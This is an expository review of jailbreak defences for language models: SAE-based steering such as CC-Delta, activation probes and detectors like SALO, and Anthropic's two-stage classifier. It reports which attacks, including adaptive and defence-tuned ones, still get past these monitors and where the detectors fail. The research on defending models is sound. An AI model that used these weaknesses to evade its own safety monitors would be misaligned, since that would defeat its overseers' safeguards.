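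Zhang and colleagues also tested three attacks tuned to get past the defence. They report average success rates of 0.4%, 4.0% and 0.4%, but the individual results for the first attack average 3.6%, mainly because it succeeded 18% of the time on Vicuna-7B. None of the three succeeded on Llama-3-8B. But in May 2026, Derya and Sunar re-tested JBShield on Llama-3-8B with attacks adapted to the defence and found much higher success rates, averaging 46% against the detector.

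## How sparse-autoencoder features are chosen and steered against jailbreaks

JBShield steers along two directions for each type of attack, but an SAE has tens of thousands of features, so an SAE-based defence needs a way to choose which ones to steer. Early work picked features that were active while a model refused. CC-Delta, the main method in this section, picks features whose activation changes when a jailbreak wrapper surrounds a request.

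### Amplifying a single refusal feature

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. They gave the model one plainly harmful request, which it refused, and listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then amplified each of these features in turn on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a benchmark of safe and unsafe prompts that includes jailbreaks, and chose the one that most increased refusals of unsafe prompts.

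To amplify a feature, they clamped it, which means fixing its coordinate z_i at a constant c. They then decoded the result and added back the SAE's reconstruction error. If w_i is the feature's column of W_dec, this gives

h′ = h + (c − z_i) w_i

Because z_i is zero at most tokens, clamping adds the vector c w_i almost everywhere, whatever the prompt is about. The table compares the effects of two clamp values with that of a system prompt that told the model to be responsible. The multi-turn attack leads up to a harmful request over several messages, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

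| Setting | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | Multi-turn attack success | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The steered model refused far more unsafe prompts, but at the higher setting it also refused two thirds of the safe ones and lost about half its score on both tests of general ability. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the test answers, so the scores fell because the model got more questions wrong. On MMLU, it chose answer C far more often than it did without steering.

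Amplifying a feature unrelated to refusal, one that makes the model talk about philosophy, lowered test scores at least as much in some cases. Strongly amplifying a single feature therefore seems to disrupt the model whatever the feature represents. Gentler settings did better against attacks that use gradient-optimised suffixes. Clamping two refusal features to 6 cut the success rate of these attacks from 53.8% to 3.3%, while MMLU dropped by 7 points. However, the attacker had optimised the suffixes without the defence in place.

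Newer work confirms that the choice of feature matters. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), adding the decoder column of one refusal feature made Qwen3-4B refuse 95% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a set of short, plainly worded questions. Adding a random feature's column instead brought refusals close to zero. The refusal feature worked less well on WildGuard.

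### How CC-Delta selects its features

Assogba and colleagues call their method Context-Conditioned Delta Steering, or CC-Delta. It learns from pairs of prompts, each consisting of a harmful request and a wrapper attack built around it. The request's tokens are the same in both prompts, but the wrapper changes their activations. For each pair i, CC-Delta encodes these tokens with the SAE, averages over them and subtracts:

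d_i = mean z(request alone) − mean z(same tokens inside the jailbreak)

The vector d_i has one entry per SAE feature. A positive entry means the wrapper made that feature less active. Comparing the same words in both prompts excludes features that respond only to the wrapper's own vocabulary, such as the name of a role-play character.

CC-Delta cannot learn from a wrapper that only adds a suffix, because tokens cannot attend to later ones and d_i would therefore be essentially zero. It also cannot learn from rewriting attacks, which have no matching tokens to compare. It can still be applied to both kinds of attack at run time.

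CC-Delta then discards every feature whose difference is non-zero in more than 95% of the pairs. Assogba and colleagues reason that a shift this common probably reflects the general style of the prompts. The rule could also discard a feature that every jailbreak has to suppress, but they report worse results without the rule.

For each remaining feature, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether the differences lean consistently to one side of zero. The test ignores zeros and ranks the other differences by absolute size. Suppose five pairs give a feature the differences 2, 3, 1, 4 and −0.5. The only negative difference is the smallest, so the negative ranks add up to 1. If each sign were a coin toss, they would add up to 1 or less in only 2 of the 32 possible outcomes, so the one-sided p-value is 0.06. CC-Delta trains on 2,020 pairs and can therefore detect much weaker tendencies.

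Testing so many features creates a problem of its own. If a wrapper affected none of 65,000 features, about 3,250 would still have p-values below 0.05 by chance. CC-Delta handles this with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p_k ≤ 0.05 k / M

CC-Delta keeps the first k features, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among them to about 5%. It runs this procedure separately for features the wrapper weakens and features the wrapper strengthens.

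Finally, it ranks the survivors by their standardised median shift:

R_f = |median(d_f)| / (std(d_f) + ε)

Here d_f is the list of differences for feature f across all pairs, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The five differences above have a median of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.6, so R_f is about 1.3. A feature that stays the same in most pairs has a median of zero and scores zero, even if it changes a lot in the others. The ranking favours features that change often and by similar amounts, and the defender steers the top n features.

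### Why the steering reduces to one dense vector

The size of the push comes from the average difference, Δ = (1/N) Σ d_i. Let m be a list of ones for the selected features and zeros for the rest, and let ⊙ mean multiplication entry by entry. CC-Delta encodes an activation h as z, shifts the selected features, decodes, and adds back the reconstruction error e:

z′ = z + α(m ⊙ Δ)

h′ = W_dec z′ + b_dec + e, where e = h − (W_dec z + b_dec)

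The decoder is affine, meaning that it multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. Substituting z′ and e therefore gives

h′ = W_dec z + αW_dec(m ⊙ Δ) + b_dec + h − W_dec z − b_dec

h′ = h + αW_dec(m ⊙ Δ)

The terms that depend on z cancel, leaving a vector that is the same for every token and prompt, so the defender can compute it once and store it. Assogba and colleagues derive this result and checked it on all four of their models. Steering with the stored vector and steering through the SAE never differed by more than 0.002%. Adding the stored vector took about 0.07 milliseconds per token, compared with 0.9 to 2.2 milliseconds for running the SAE.

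At run time, CC-Delta is ordinary dense steering with a vector chosen using the SAE. The intervention is sparse only in that the vector is built from few SAE features. It can change every dimension of the activation, and it adds the same amount whether or not the selected features are active at that token.

If m selected every feature, W_dec Δ would be the average difference between the rebuilt activations of the plain request and the wrapped one. This would be close to the difference in means computed from the original activations of the same tokens, without an SAE. CC-Delta instead splits the difference into one term per feature and keeps only n terms.

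Inserting an SAE can change a model's behavior even without steering, as long as the SAE's reconstruction error is not added back. Adding it back would restore the original activation h. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted pretrained SAEs into models from four families and cut jailbreak success by up to a factor of five. Attacks succeeded less often with sparser SAEs, and the loss in normal performance depended on the layer.

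### Results against fixed attacks

Assogba and colleagues tested CC-Delta on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using publicly available SAEs at one middle layer of each. They split 808 harmful requests from two benchmarks equally into training and test sets, and applied six wrapper attacks and six rewriting attacks to each request. They used only five of the wrapper attacks for training, so seven of the twelve attacks in the test were new.

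The closest baseline is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which steers along the difference between the mean activations for plain requests and jailbreak prompts at the same layer. Two other baselines fine-tune the model. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's activations during training and teaches it to respond safely despite the perturbations. Circuit breakers train the model so that its activations on harmful content become perpendicular to the original ones, which disrupts the reply. A fourth baseline, the self-reminder, adds a written instruction to behave responsibly.

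Two automatic judges rate the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 100, and the safety score is 100 minus the average rating. Utility is the average of three scores: MMLU, IFEval (a test of following instructions) and a language model's rating of fluency. For CC-Delta and CAA, the table shows the safest setting at which none of these three scores fell by more than 10 points. Each cell gives safety, then utility.

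| Model | No defence | CC-Delta | CAA | Self-reminder | LAT | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 60.4 / 70.5 | 60.1 / 74.8 | 91.3 / 65.5 | 83.2 / 34.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 70.1 / 80.7 | 63.8 / 84.2 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 87.4 / 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 67.4 / 84.2 | 77.3 / 84.2 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 74.3 / 84.4 |
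| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 57.3 / 80.8 | 64.1 / 85.1 | 79.5 / 83.1 | 86.2 / 50.7 |

CC-Delta's safety score was 13.1 points higher than CAA's on Qwen and 6.7 higher on Llama, but only 0.4 higher on Gemma 2 9B. On Gemma 2 9B, CAA did better against the attacks both methods had trained on, while CC-Delta did better against new ones. CC-Delta also did better against new attacks on the other three models, including rewriting attacks that it could not have used for training. Another dense method, which rescales and shifts each activation dimension at every layer, came close to CC-Delta on Qwen, with a safety score of 68.8 and a utility score of 81.6.

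On Llama, two other baselines, the self-reminder and circuit breakers, were both at least as safe as CC-Delta and preserved more utility. LAT was better than CC-Delta on both measures on Qwen, and much safer on the two Gemma models, though there it reduced utility more. According to Assogba and colleagues, CC-Delta at an intermediate setting can match LAT's safety on Llama with much less loss of utility. It also lets the defender adjust the trade-off at run time, whereas a fine-tuned model has one fixed setting. They note that LAT and circuit breakers used about twice as much training data, which makes the comparison uneven.

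With no limit on utility loss, CC-Delta's safety score rises to about 99 on all four models. But its fluency falls to 19.8 on the smaller Gemma, 6.1 on Qwen and zero on the other two, so most of these replies are safe because they are unreadable.

The utility score is also unfair to circuit breakers. The judge rates fluency on replies to harmful requests, and circuit breakers are designed to derail those replies. On Qwen, their fluency score was 1.9, but they scored 73.1 on MMLU and 77.0 on IFEval. CC-Delta scored 73.7 and 72.8 on these tests, and its safety score was almost 16 points lower than theirs. A developer who cares about harmless use and doesn't mind garbled answers to harmful requests could reasonably prefer circuit breakers on this model. On Gemma 2 9B, circuit breakers did damage the model, lowering its IFEval score from 81.1 to 35.0.

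### Results against an attack that adapts

The twelve attacks are fixed templates or rewrites that are not tailored to the target model. Assogba and colleagues also used PAIR, in which a second model revises the prompt up to twenty times based on the target's replies. The table shows safety scores against PAIR when each utility measure could fall by at most 10 or 25 points. The last column shows scores for OpenAI's commercial moderation service, which checks the undefended model's replies.

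| Model | No defence | CC-Delta, 10-point limit | CC-Delta, 25-point limit | CAA, 25-point limit | Moderation of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.0 | 29.6 | 67.5 | 48.4 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 | 25.2 | 34.1 | 22.4 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 32.0 | 66.7 | 18.3 | 35.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3 | 36.4 | 62.9 | 27.5 | 41.3 |

CC-Delta was clearly better than CAA here, especially on Llama, where CAA had almost no effect. But at the 10-point limit, PAIR still got harmful answers most of the time, and the moderation service did better than CC-Delta on every model. CC-Delta beat the service on three of the four models only when it was allowed to do more damage than that limit permits.

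On the twelve fixed attacks, checking prompts with the same service gave safety scores between 78.9 and 84.3, 8 to 19 points above CC-Delta at the 10-point limit. Assogba and colleagues assume that moderation doesn't reduce utility, so they don't count harmless prompts that the service might block. Even so, an external filter looks like the better first defence, and steering could be added for prompts that pass it.

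### What the selection steps contribute

To find out which steps matter, Assogba and colleagues removed them separately and together on Llama, the model with the largest gap between CC-Delta and CAA over the full range of settings. Comparing all tokens in the two prompts, instead of only the request's tokens, worsened the trade-off between safety and usefulness and caused large drops in MMLU. Keeping the matched tokens but ranking features by the size of their average difference, without the statistical tests, had the same effects. Removing both steps produced high safety scores only by destroying the model's usefulness.

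With a CAA vector computed from the matched tokens alone, without an SAE, increasing the strength no longer improved safety. This vector is roughly what CC-Delta would use if it kept every feature, so the gain on Llama depends on discarding most features. The experiments don't show whether selection matters as much on the other models, especially Gemma 2 9B, where CC-Delta and CAA were nearly tied on the fixed attacks.

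CC-Delta needed tens to hundreds of features to be effective. Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier SAE steering performed poorly because it used only a few features and relied too much on the features' labels. O'Brien and colleagues steered one or two features, but they also used a smaller SAE, an earlier layer and a different selection rule, so the number of features may not fully explain their worse results. Across 13 SAEs for the Gemma models, neither an SAE's sparsity nor its reconstruction accuracy consistently predicted how well steering would work.

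The features that CC-Delta chose would have been hard to pick out by their labels. On Llama, the top feature's label refers to legal limits on speech and assembly, which seems relevant, but others in the top 25 have labels about circular shapes, Java classes and healthy drinks. Four have no recorded activations from which to write a label. All 25 were less active inside the jailbreak than in the plain request, and 19 were not active inside the jailbreak at all. CC-Delta mostly restores features that the jailbreak wrapper suppressed, although this alone doesn't prove that their loss caused the jailbreak.

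### The cost to instruction-following

The main drawback of CC-Delta is that it makes the model worse at following instructions. At the 10-point limit, IFEval scores fell by 6.8 to 9.4 points, while MMLU fell by no more than 2.6. As steering became stronger, IFEval declined roughly in line with the gain in safety. With no limit, Qwen's MMLU score was 73.4, less than a point below the undefended model's, but its IFEval score fell from 80.2 to 30.0.

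This is probably because many wrappers are themselves instructions, such as to play a character or use a particular format. CC-Delta restores the features that such instructions suppress, so steering may weaken the effect of instructions in general. If so, choosing better features might reduce this side effect but could not remove it. Scores on MMLU's multiple-choice questions would hardly change, so a defence tested only on MMLU can look much safer for ordinary users than it is.

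As safety rose, the model's compliance with OR-Bench prompts, which sound alarming but are harmless, fell more slowly than its IFEval score or fluency. Assogba and colleagues tested each setting on about 16,000 prompts.

### Steering every prompt or only flagged ones

CC-Delta steers every prompt, so its side effects reach ordinary users too. JBShield's mitigation avoids most of them by acting only when its detector flags a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues compared constant and conditional steering, with their refusal feature clamped to 12. In the conditional version, a separate classifier turned steering on only for prompts it classified as unsafe.

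The conditional version refused 85.9% of unsafe WildGuard prompts and 9.1% of safe ones. It scored 66.2% on MMLU and 84.7% on GSM8K, close to the unsteered model's scores. It kept 73% of the increase in correct refusals that came from steering every prompt, but only 5% of the increase in wrongful refusals.

These figures probably overstate how well the approach works, because the WildGuard team built the classifier and WildGuard prompts made up much of the test. Any jailbreak that the classifier misses reaches the undefended model, which is why the conditional version refused fewer unsafe prompts. The system could also simply block the prompts that a classifier flags, instead of steering the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering on prompts that a classifier scores as borderline.

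A feature's own activation could in principle determine when to steer, without a separate classifier. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by multiplying the refusal feature's value instead of setting it to a constant. A factor of 250 cut the MMLU score to 43.7% and did not increase refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts. The feature evidently has a nonzero value even on exam questions. The idea seems better suited to toxic language, where *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) describes features that are near zero except on a few relevant stretches of text. Its method steers only at tokens where a feature's activation exceeds 0.1.

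Other methods adjust steering more gradually than an on-off switch. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adapts the strength to the activations at each layer, steering strongly only where it detects undesired content, and reports a better trade-off between toxicity and fluency. *GAPS* (2026) also limits which dimensions of the activation change, steering a dimension only if its current value is more likely under the undesired concept than under the desired one. Both methods are more complex than steering with a fixed vector because they aim to leave harmless text unchanged.

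### Choosing features separately for each prompt

*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) chooses some of the features afresh for every prompt. The method first lets the unsteered model begin its reply, then estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to that beginning by multiplying the feature's activation by the gradient. It sets the largest contributors to zero while the model writes its final answer. For the first few tokens of that answer, it also strengthens a fixed set of refusal features.

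Ding and colleagues find the refusal features from 16 pairs of instructions and refusals. They score each feature by its average activation on the refusals minus the higher of its averages on ordinary answers and on harmful ones. This excludes features that are active regardless of an answer's content. An optional gate applies the procedure only to prompts it rates high-risk.

Setting feature j to zero removes z_j w_j from the rebuilt activation. This amount varies by token, and the set of suppressed features varies by prompt, so the method cannot be reduced to one stored vector as CC-Delta can. It also needs an extra partial run of the model, with gradients, for every prompt it steers.

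The tests used two small Qwen3.5 models and 900 harmful requests embedded in elaborate jailbreak prompts. Earlier SAE steering methods either had too little effect or reduced harmful answers by making the text incoherent. REINS produced far fewer harmful answers and many more coherent refusals, while largely preserving scores on two difficult knowledge tests. However, both models were base models, released without the chat training that normally teaches refusal, so the experiments mostly measure how well steering can create refusals rather than restore them. The tests also compared REINS only with other SAE methods, so a well-chosen dense vector might have done as well.

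## What a detector responds to: attack wording, harmful content or compliance

Researchers training a jailbreak detector can label the training prompts by any of three properties: whether the prompt has the form of an attack, such as a role-play template or an optimised suffix; whether the request is harmful, however the user words it; or whether the model complies. These labels agree on many prompts, so a detector can learn one of them when its designer intended another.

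The table shows four prompts on which they disagree. It assumes a model that refuses plain harmful requests and answers benign ones.

| Prompt | Has the form of an attack | Request is harmful | Model complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | No | Yes | No |
| Benign request in a jailbreak template | Yes | No | Yes |
| Failed jailbreak | Yes | Yes | No |
| Successful jailbreak | Yes | Yes | Yes |

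Comparing a detector's scores on pairs of prompts that differ in only one property shows which property it responds to. A failed jailbreak and a plain harmful request differ only in attack wording. A successful jailbreak and a benign request in the same template differ only in harmful content. A successful jailbreak and a failed one differ only in whether the model complies.

Few studies make these comparisons. A typical test set contains jailbreaks and ordinary benign prompts, which differ in both form and harm, so a detector that responds to only one of these would still do well. For example, JBShield's high error rate on benign requests in role-play templates appeared only when its developers deliberately built such prompts.

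The best label depends on what the detector is for. A company that wants to find users who attack its models should flag failed jailbreaks too, while one that only wants to prevent harmful answers can let them pass. Compliance alone isn't enough as a label, because a model complies with nearly all ordinary requests.

### Probes that learn the wording of harmful requests

Detectors trained to recognise harm often learn phrasing instead. Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from benign ones using the last token's final-layer activation in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but between 0% and 43% on harmful requests from two unfamiliar datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench. Probes on the largest models did no better than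 those on the small ones.

Since those two datasets contain only harmful requests, an accuracy of zero means the probe classified every request as benign. The probe might still have scored them higher than benign prompts, with the threshold set too high. Accuracy at a fixed threshold can't distinguish this from a complete loss of the signal.

Other tests show more directly that the probes relied on wording. A naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases, not the model's activations, scored above 95% on most pairs of familiar datasets. High accuracy on these datasets is therefore poor evidence that a probe has found a representation of harm.

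The researchers also had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of the prompts based on AdvBench and HarmBench. They flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, which use alarming words in harmless ways, as in killing a Python process.

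The training data probably explain much of this. The benign prompts came from general collections of instructions and factual questions, and the harmful ones from collections with their own typical phrasing. A probe could separate them by phrasing alone, so training did not require it to learn anything else. The activations may still contain information about harm that a probe trained on better data would use. Farzam and colleagues' prompts partly remove this shortcut by placing harmful and benign requests in the same framings.

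A detector without a trained probe can have the same problem. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measured how a model's uncertainty changes over the course of a prompt. They applied the output matrix to a middle layer's activations, which gives a provisional probability p_t(v) for each possible next token v at position t. The entropy of these probabilities is

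H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The score that worked best for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B was the share of steps from one token to the next at which entropy falls. For example, a prompt with entropies 5, 4, 4.5 and 3 has two falls in three steps, so it scores 0.67.

This score had an average AUROC of 0.941 on both models about two thirds of the way through the layers. The positive examples, which Nikolenko and colleagues call jailbreaks, were harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The researchers did not check whether the models complied, so the label was closest to harmful content.

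They then replaced the benign prompts with those from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful requests in style. The average AUROC fell to 0.348 on Llama and 0.347 on Qwen. A value below 0.5 means that the detector usually scored benign prompts as more suspicious than harmful ones. Against StrongREJECT on Llama, the AUROC was only 0.09, so reversing the score would have given 0.91.

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score reflects a prompt's structure rather than its harmfulness. They argue that this matters less in ordinary use, where few benign prompts resemble attacks. But they did not compare the score with simple baselines such as prompt length, which they acknowledge affects entropy. A much simpler measure might separate ordinary prompts from harmful ones just as well.

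### Predicting whether a jailbreak succeeds

Predicting compliance requires examples of failed jailbreaks. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They report 10,800 attempts, perhaps because they also count the 300 unaltered requests. A classifier judged whether each of five models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, gave a harmful answer.

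Most attempts failed. The median attack method's success rate ranged from 2% on Llama 3.2 3B to 26% on Ministral 8B. The best method for each model succeeded more often, from 14% of the time on Llama 3.2 3B to over 90% on Ministral.

For each model, the researchers trained three types of probe (linear, an MLP with one hidden layer of eight units, and a small transformer) on equal numbers of successful and failed jailbreak attempts. The input was the activation of the prompt's last token, averaged over all layers, so the probes made their predictions before the model had written anything. On new prompts from the same 35 methods, accuracy exceeded 80% on both Llama models and Ministral, and was at least 70% on Gemma and Qwen.

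Some of this accuracy could come from recognising the attack method. Suppose method A succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts and method B in 10 of 100. A probe that predicts success for every A attempt and failure for every B attempt is right 90% of the time, even if it cannot distinguish a successful A attempt from a failed one.

Such a probe should do badly on an attack method it wasn't trained on. Kirch and colleagues tested this by training probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and testing them on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and accuracy on individual attacks was often worse than guessing. Probes transferred better to new attacks on Ministral, which had no explicit safety training.

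Kirch and colleagues interpret the poor transfer as evidence that different attacks succeed through different features. The probes would also transfer poorly if they had learned to recognise attack methods. The researchers concede that all attacks might share a feature that these probes did not find.

They also used the probes to change the model's behaviour. With the linear probe, they steered along its weight vector. An MLP probe has no single weight vector, so they adjusted the activation by repeated small steps:

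h′ = h − η ∂L/∂h

Here η is the step size and L measures how far the probe's prediction is from a chosen target. If the target is a confident prediction that the jailbreak will fail, each step moves the activation towards values the probe associates with failed jailbreaks. The researchers made these changes at a middle layer for every token of the prompt and reply, and kept only settings that left MMLU scores close to normal.

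Moving activations towards predicted jailbreak failure reduced harmful answers with all three probes. The MLP worked best and outperformed one round of safety fine-tuning on the same data. Using the MLP to move activations towards predicted jailbreak success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers. The linear probe had weaker effects in both directions, which Kirch and colleagues take as evidence that the relevant features are non-linear. But they searched 24 settings per direction for the MLP and only five for the linear probe, which may account for some of the difference.

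These experiments used 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak around them. Changing the activations still affected the model's responses, which suggests that the probes learned more than how to recognise attack methods. The results don't show that the original jailbreaks succeeded by changing the same features.

### Reading activations across layers and tokens

Text added after a request can change the last token's activation but not the activations of the request's own tokens. Hu, Wang and colleagues used this fact to design SALO (Sparse Activation Localization Operator) in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (ICML 2026).

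To choose which activations the detector should read, they patched activations from harmful prompts into nearly identical benign ones, such as from a question about bombs into one about cakes, and recorded when the model refused. The effect was strongest in the middle layers at the token just after the harmful word. In Llama 3.2 3B, patching three layers at that token caused refusal in over 60% of cases at the best depth, compared with about 30% at the last token. A detector that reads only the last token may therefore miss the strongest signal.

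SALO takes the activations of all tokens at about eleven middle layers and arranges them in a grid, with layers along one axis and tokens along the other. Small filters slide over this grid, each covering three neighbouring layers and two, three or five neighbouring tokens. Each filter computes a value at every position, and SALO keeps the highest value from each filter. A linear classifier combines these values into a score, so a brief pattern can raise the score wherever it occurs in the prompt.

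The researchers trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts from two public safety datasets, after removing those marked as jailbreaks. The training labels therefore marked whether a prompt was harmful, and the attacks in the test were new to the detector. The researchers set the threshold so that SALO flagged 10% of the safe questions in XSTest. The table compares SALO with a linear probe. The attack in the third column supplies the start of the model's reply, and a genetic algorithm has improved the role-play templates.

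| Model and detector | Plain harmful requests flagged | Supplied reply opening flagged | Optimised suffix flagged | Role-play template flagged | XSTest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, linear probe | 99.0% | 96.5% | 82.9% | 99.2% | 0.930 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SALO | 99.0% | 99.4% | 88.3% | 98.8% | 0.946 |
| Mistral 7B, linear probe | 98.7% | 68.1% | 71.0% | 32.0% | 0.970 |
| Mistral 7B, SALO | 99.0% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 0.932 |
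| Llama 3.1 8B, linear probe | 93.4% | 87.3% | 64.2% | 98.8% | 0.949 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SALO | 98.3% | 98.8% | 85.4% | 100.0% | 0.948 |

SALO's biggest advantage was on Mistral's role-play templates. On optimised suffixes, its detection rate was 5 to 26 percentage points higher than the linear probe's. The paper's text claims a margin of up to 75%, which these figures do not support.

The linear probe's AUROC on XSTest was also high, at 0.93 to 0.97, whereas Wang, Wei and colleagues' probes flagged up to 80% of the benchmark's safe questions. The two results are not directly comparable because AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but the high AUROC suggests that a linear probe can do more than respond to alarming words.

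Two simpler detectors in the same paper show how the choice of tokens affects what a detector measures. Hu and colleagues computed two difference-in-means directions from SALO's training data, one using activations averaged over all tokens and the other using only the last token. On Llama, the averaged version flagged every jailbreak but only 32% of plain harmful requests, and its XSTest AUROC was 0.49. It evidently responded to the form of the attacks, although its training data was labeled for harm.

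The last-token version of the detector had an AUROC of 0.90 on XSTest but flagged only 0.4% of prompts with optimised suffixes. Without a defence, 88% of such prompts failed to jailbreak Llama. The suffix therefore lowered the detector's score even when the jailbreak failed, so the score on these prompts didn't reflect whether the request was harmful or whether Llama complied.

SALO flagged both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, as a detector of harm should. But the tests didn't include benign requests inside jailbreak templates, so they can't rule out that the templates triggered SALO on some of the jailbreaks. The argument that later text cannot change earlier activations doesn't apply when the template comes before the request, so it doesn't explain SALO's success on role-play templates.

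Hu and colleagues add that SALO depends on the model recognising the harm, so it may miss encoded requests that the model fails to decode. In a test on 70 requests with suffixes optimised to evade SALO, its detection rate fell from 98.6% to 84.3%, but most of the prompts that escaped it no longer produced harmful answers.

### Why SAE features can be worse detectors

SAE features made jailbreak detection worse in a benchmark called SAEGuardBench, although an SAE seems well suited to detection because it separates an activation into features that people can label. Rahman, in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (2026), compared eight detection methods on six datasets. The table shows the AUROC of classifiers that used the original activations and of classifiers that used SAE features.

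| Model | Original activations | SAE features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 | −0.237 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 | −0.213 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 | −0.391 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 | −0.051 |

Rahman reports that wider SAEs, other layers and non-linear classifiers did not close the gap. He attributes this to SAE training rewarding accurate reconstruction, which depends mostly on the directions along which activations vary a lot. A direction with little variation adds little to the reconstruction error, even if it perfectly separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

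Suppose an activation has a topic coordinate with variance 100 and a harm coordinate that is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. If the two groups are equally large, the harm coordinate has variance 1. An SAE that reproduces the topic coordinate and drops the harm coordinate still captures 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%. But if topic and harm are unrelated, a detector that uses only the SAE's features can do no better than guess.

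Rahman found a less extreme version of this in real activations. One component of the safety-related directions accounted for 13% of the variance in the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, but 58% of the variance in the part the SAE left out. A classifier given both the SAE features and the original activations reached 88% to 106% of the performance of one given the original activations alone.

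These results come from a single-author preprint, and the Llama 3.1 8B figure looks too low to be typical of SAEs for that model. An AUROC of 0.477 is about chance, yet Assogba and colleagues found SAE features on the same model that changed consistently when a wrapper surrounded a request, so those features must contain some information about the form of an attack. The perfect AUROC on the 70B model may mean that wording alone could separate the prompts. The SAEs' disadvantage appeared on all four models, so it is probably real, but its size may depend on the SAE and the datasets.

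SAE features could still help a human reviewer. Rahman proposes flagging prompts with a probe on the original activations, then listing the labels of each flagged prompt's most active SAE features. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.957 on jailbreak datasets held out from training, and 98% of harmful prompts had a safety-related label among their top ten features. To judge how informative the labels are, we would also need the percentage for harmless prompts.

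The labels also may not explain why the probe flagged a prompt. If the SAE discarded the direction that the probe used, the labels can't describe it. They may correctly indicate that a prompt mentions weapons when the probe flagged it because of its role-play template.

### When jailbreaks are rare

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak, and a detector catches 95% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 1% of other prompts. Among a million prompts, it catches 95 of the 100 jailbreaks and wrongly flags 9,999 of the remaining 999,900. Only 95 of the 10,094 flags, or 0.94%, are correct.

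In general, if π is the share of prompts that are jailbreaks, r the share of jailbreaks caught and f the false positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With the same values of π and r, half of the flags would be correct only if f fell to about 0.0095%, or one benign prompt in 10,500. A test set with a few hundred benign prompts is too small to measure such a low rate. A detector that flags none of 300 benign prompts could still flag 1% of benign prompts overall.

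A flag therefore needs to trigger something milder than a refusal, at least at first. The developer can run a slower, more accurate check on flagged prompts, so that most false alarms never affect the user. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes in systems like this.

### Probes in production

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the model's activations during each exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a separate language model, fine-tuned as a classifier, also scores the exchange. A weighted average of the two scores then determines whether the system stops the reply.

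The probe's training label covers the entire exchange, including the reply, so the probe can detect harmful content as the model writes it, rather than having to predict from the prompt whether the model will comply. However, an exchange labelled harmful may begin with many harmless tokens, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for correctly scoring those tokens as harmless.

To deal with this, the researchers average the probe's raw scores over 16 neighbouring tokens and weight the training loss towards the positions with the highest averages. If z̄_t is the average at token t, its weight is

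w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

where τ is a constant that they set to 1. With two positions scoring −3 and 3, the weights are about 0.002 and 0.998. In a harmful exchange, the probe can give the harmless opening a low score at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm receives most of the weight and so a large penalty.

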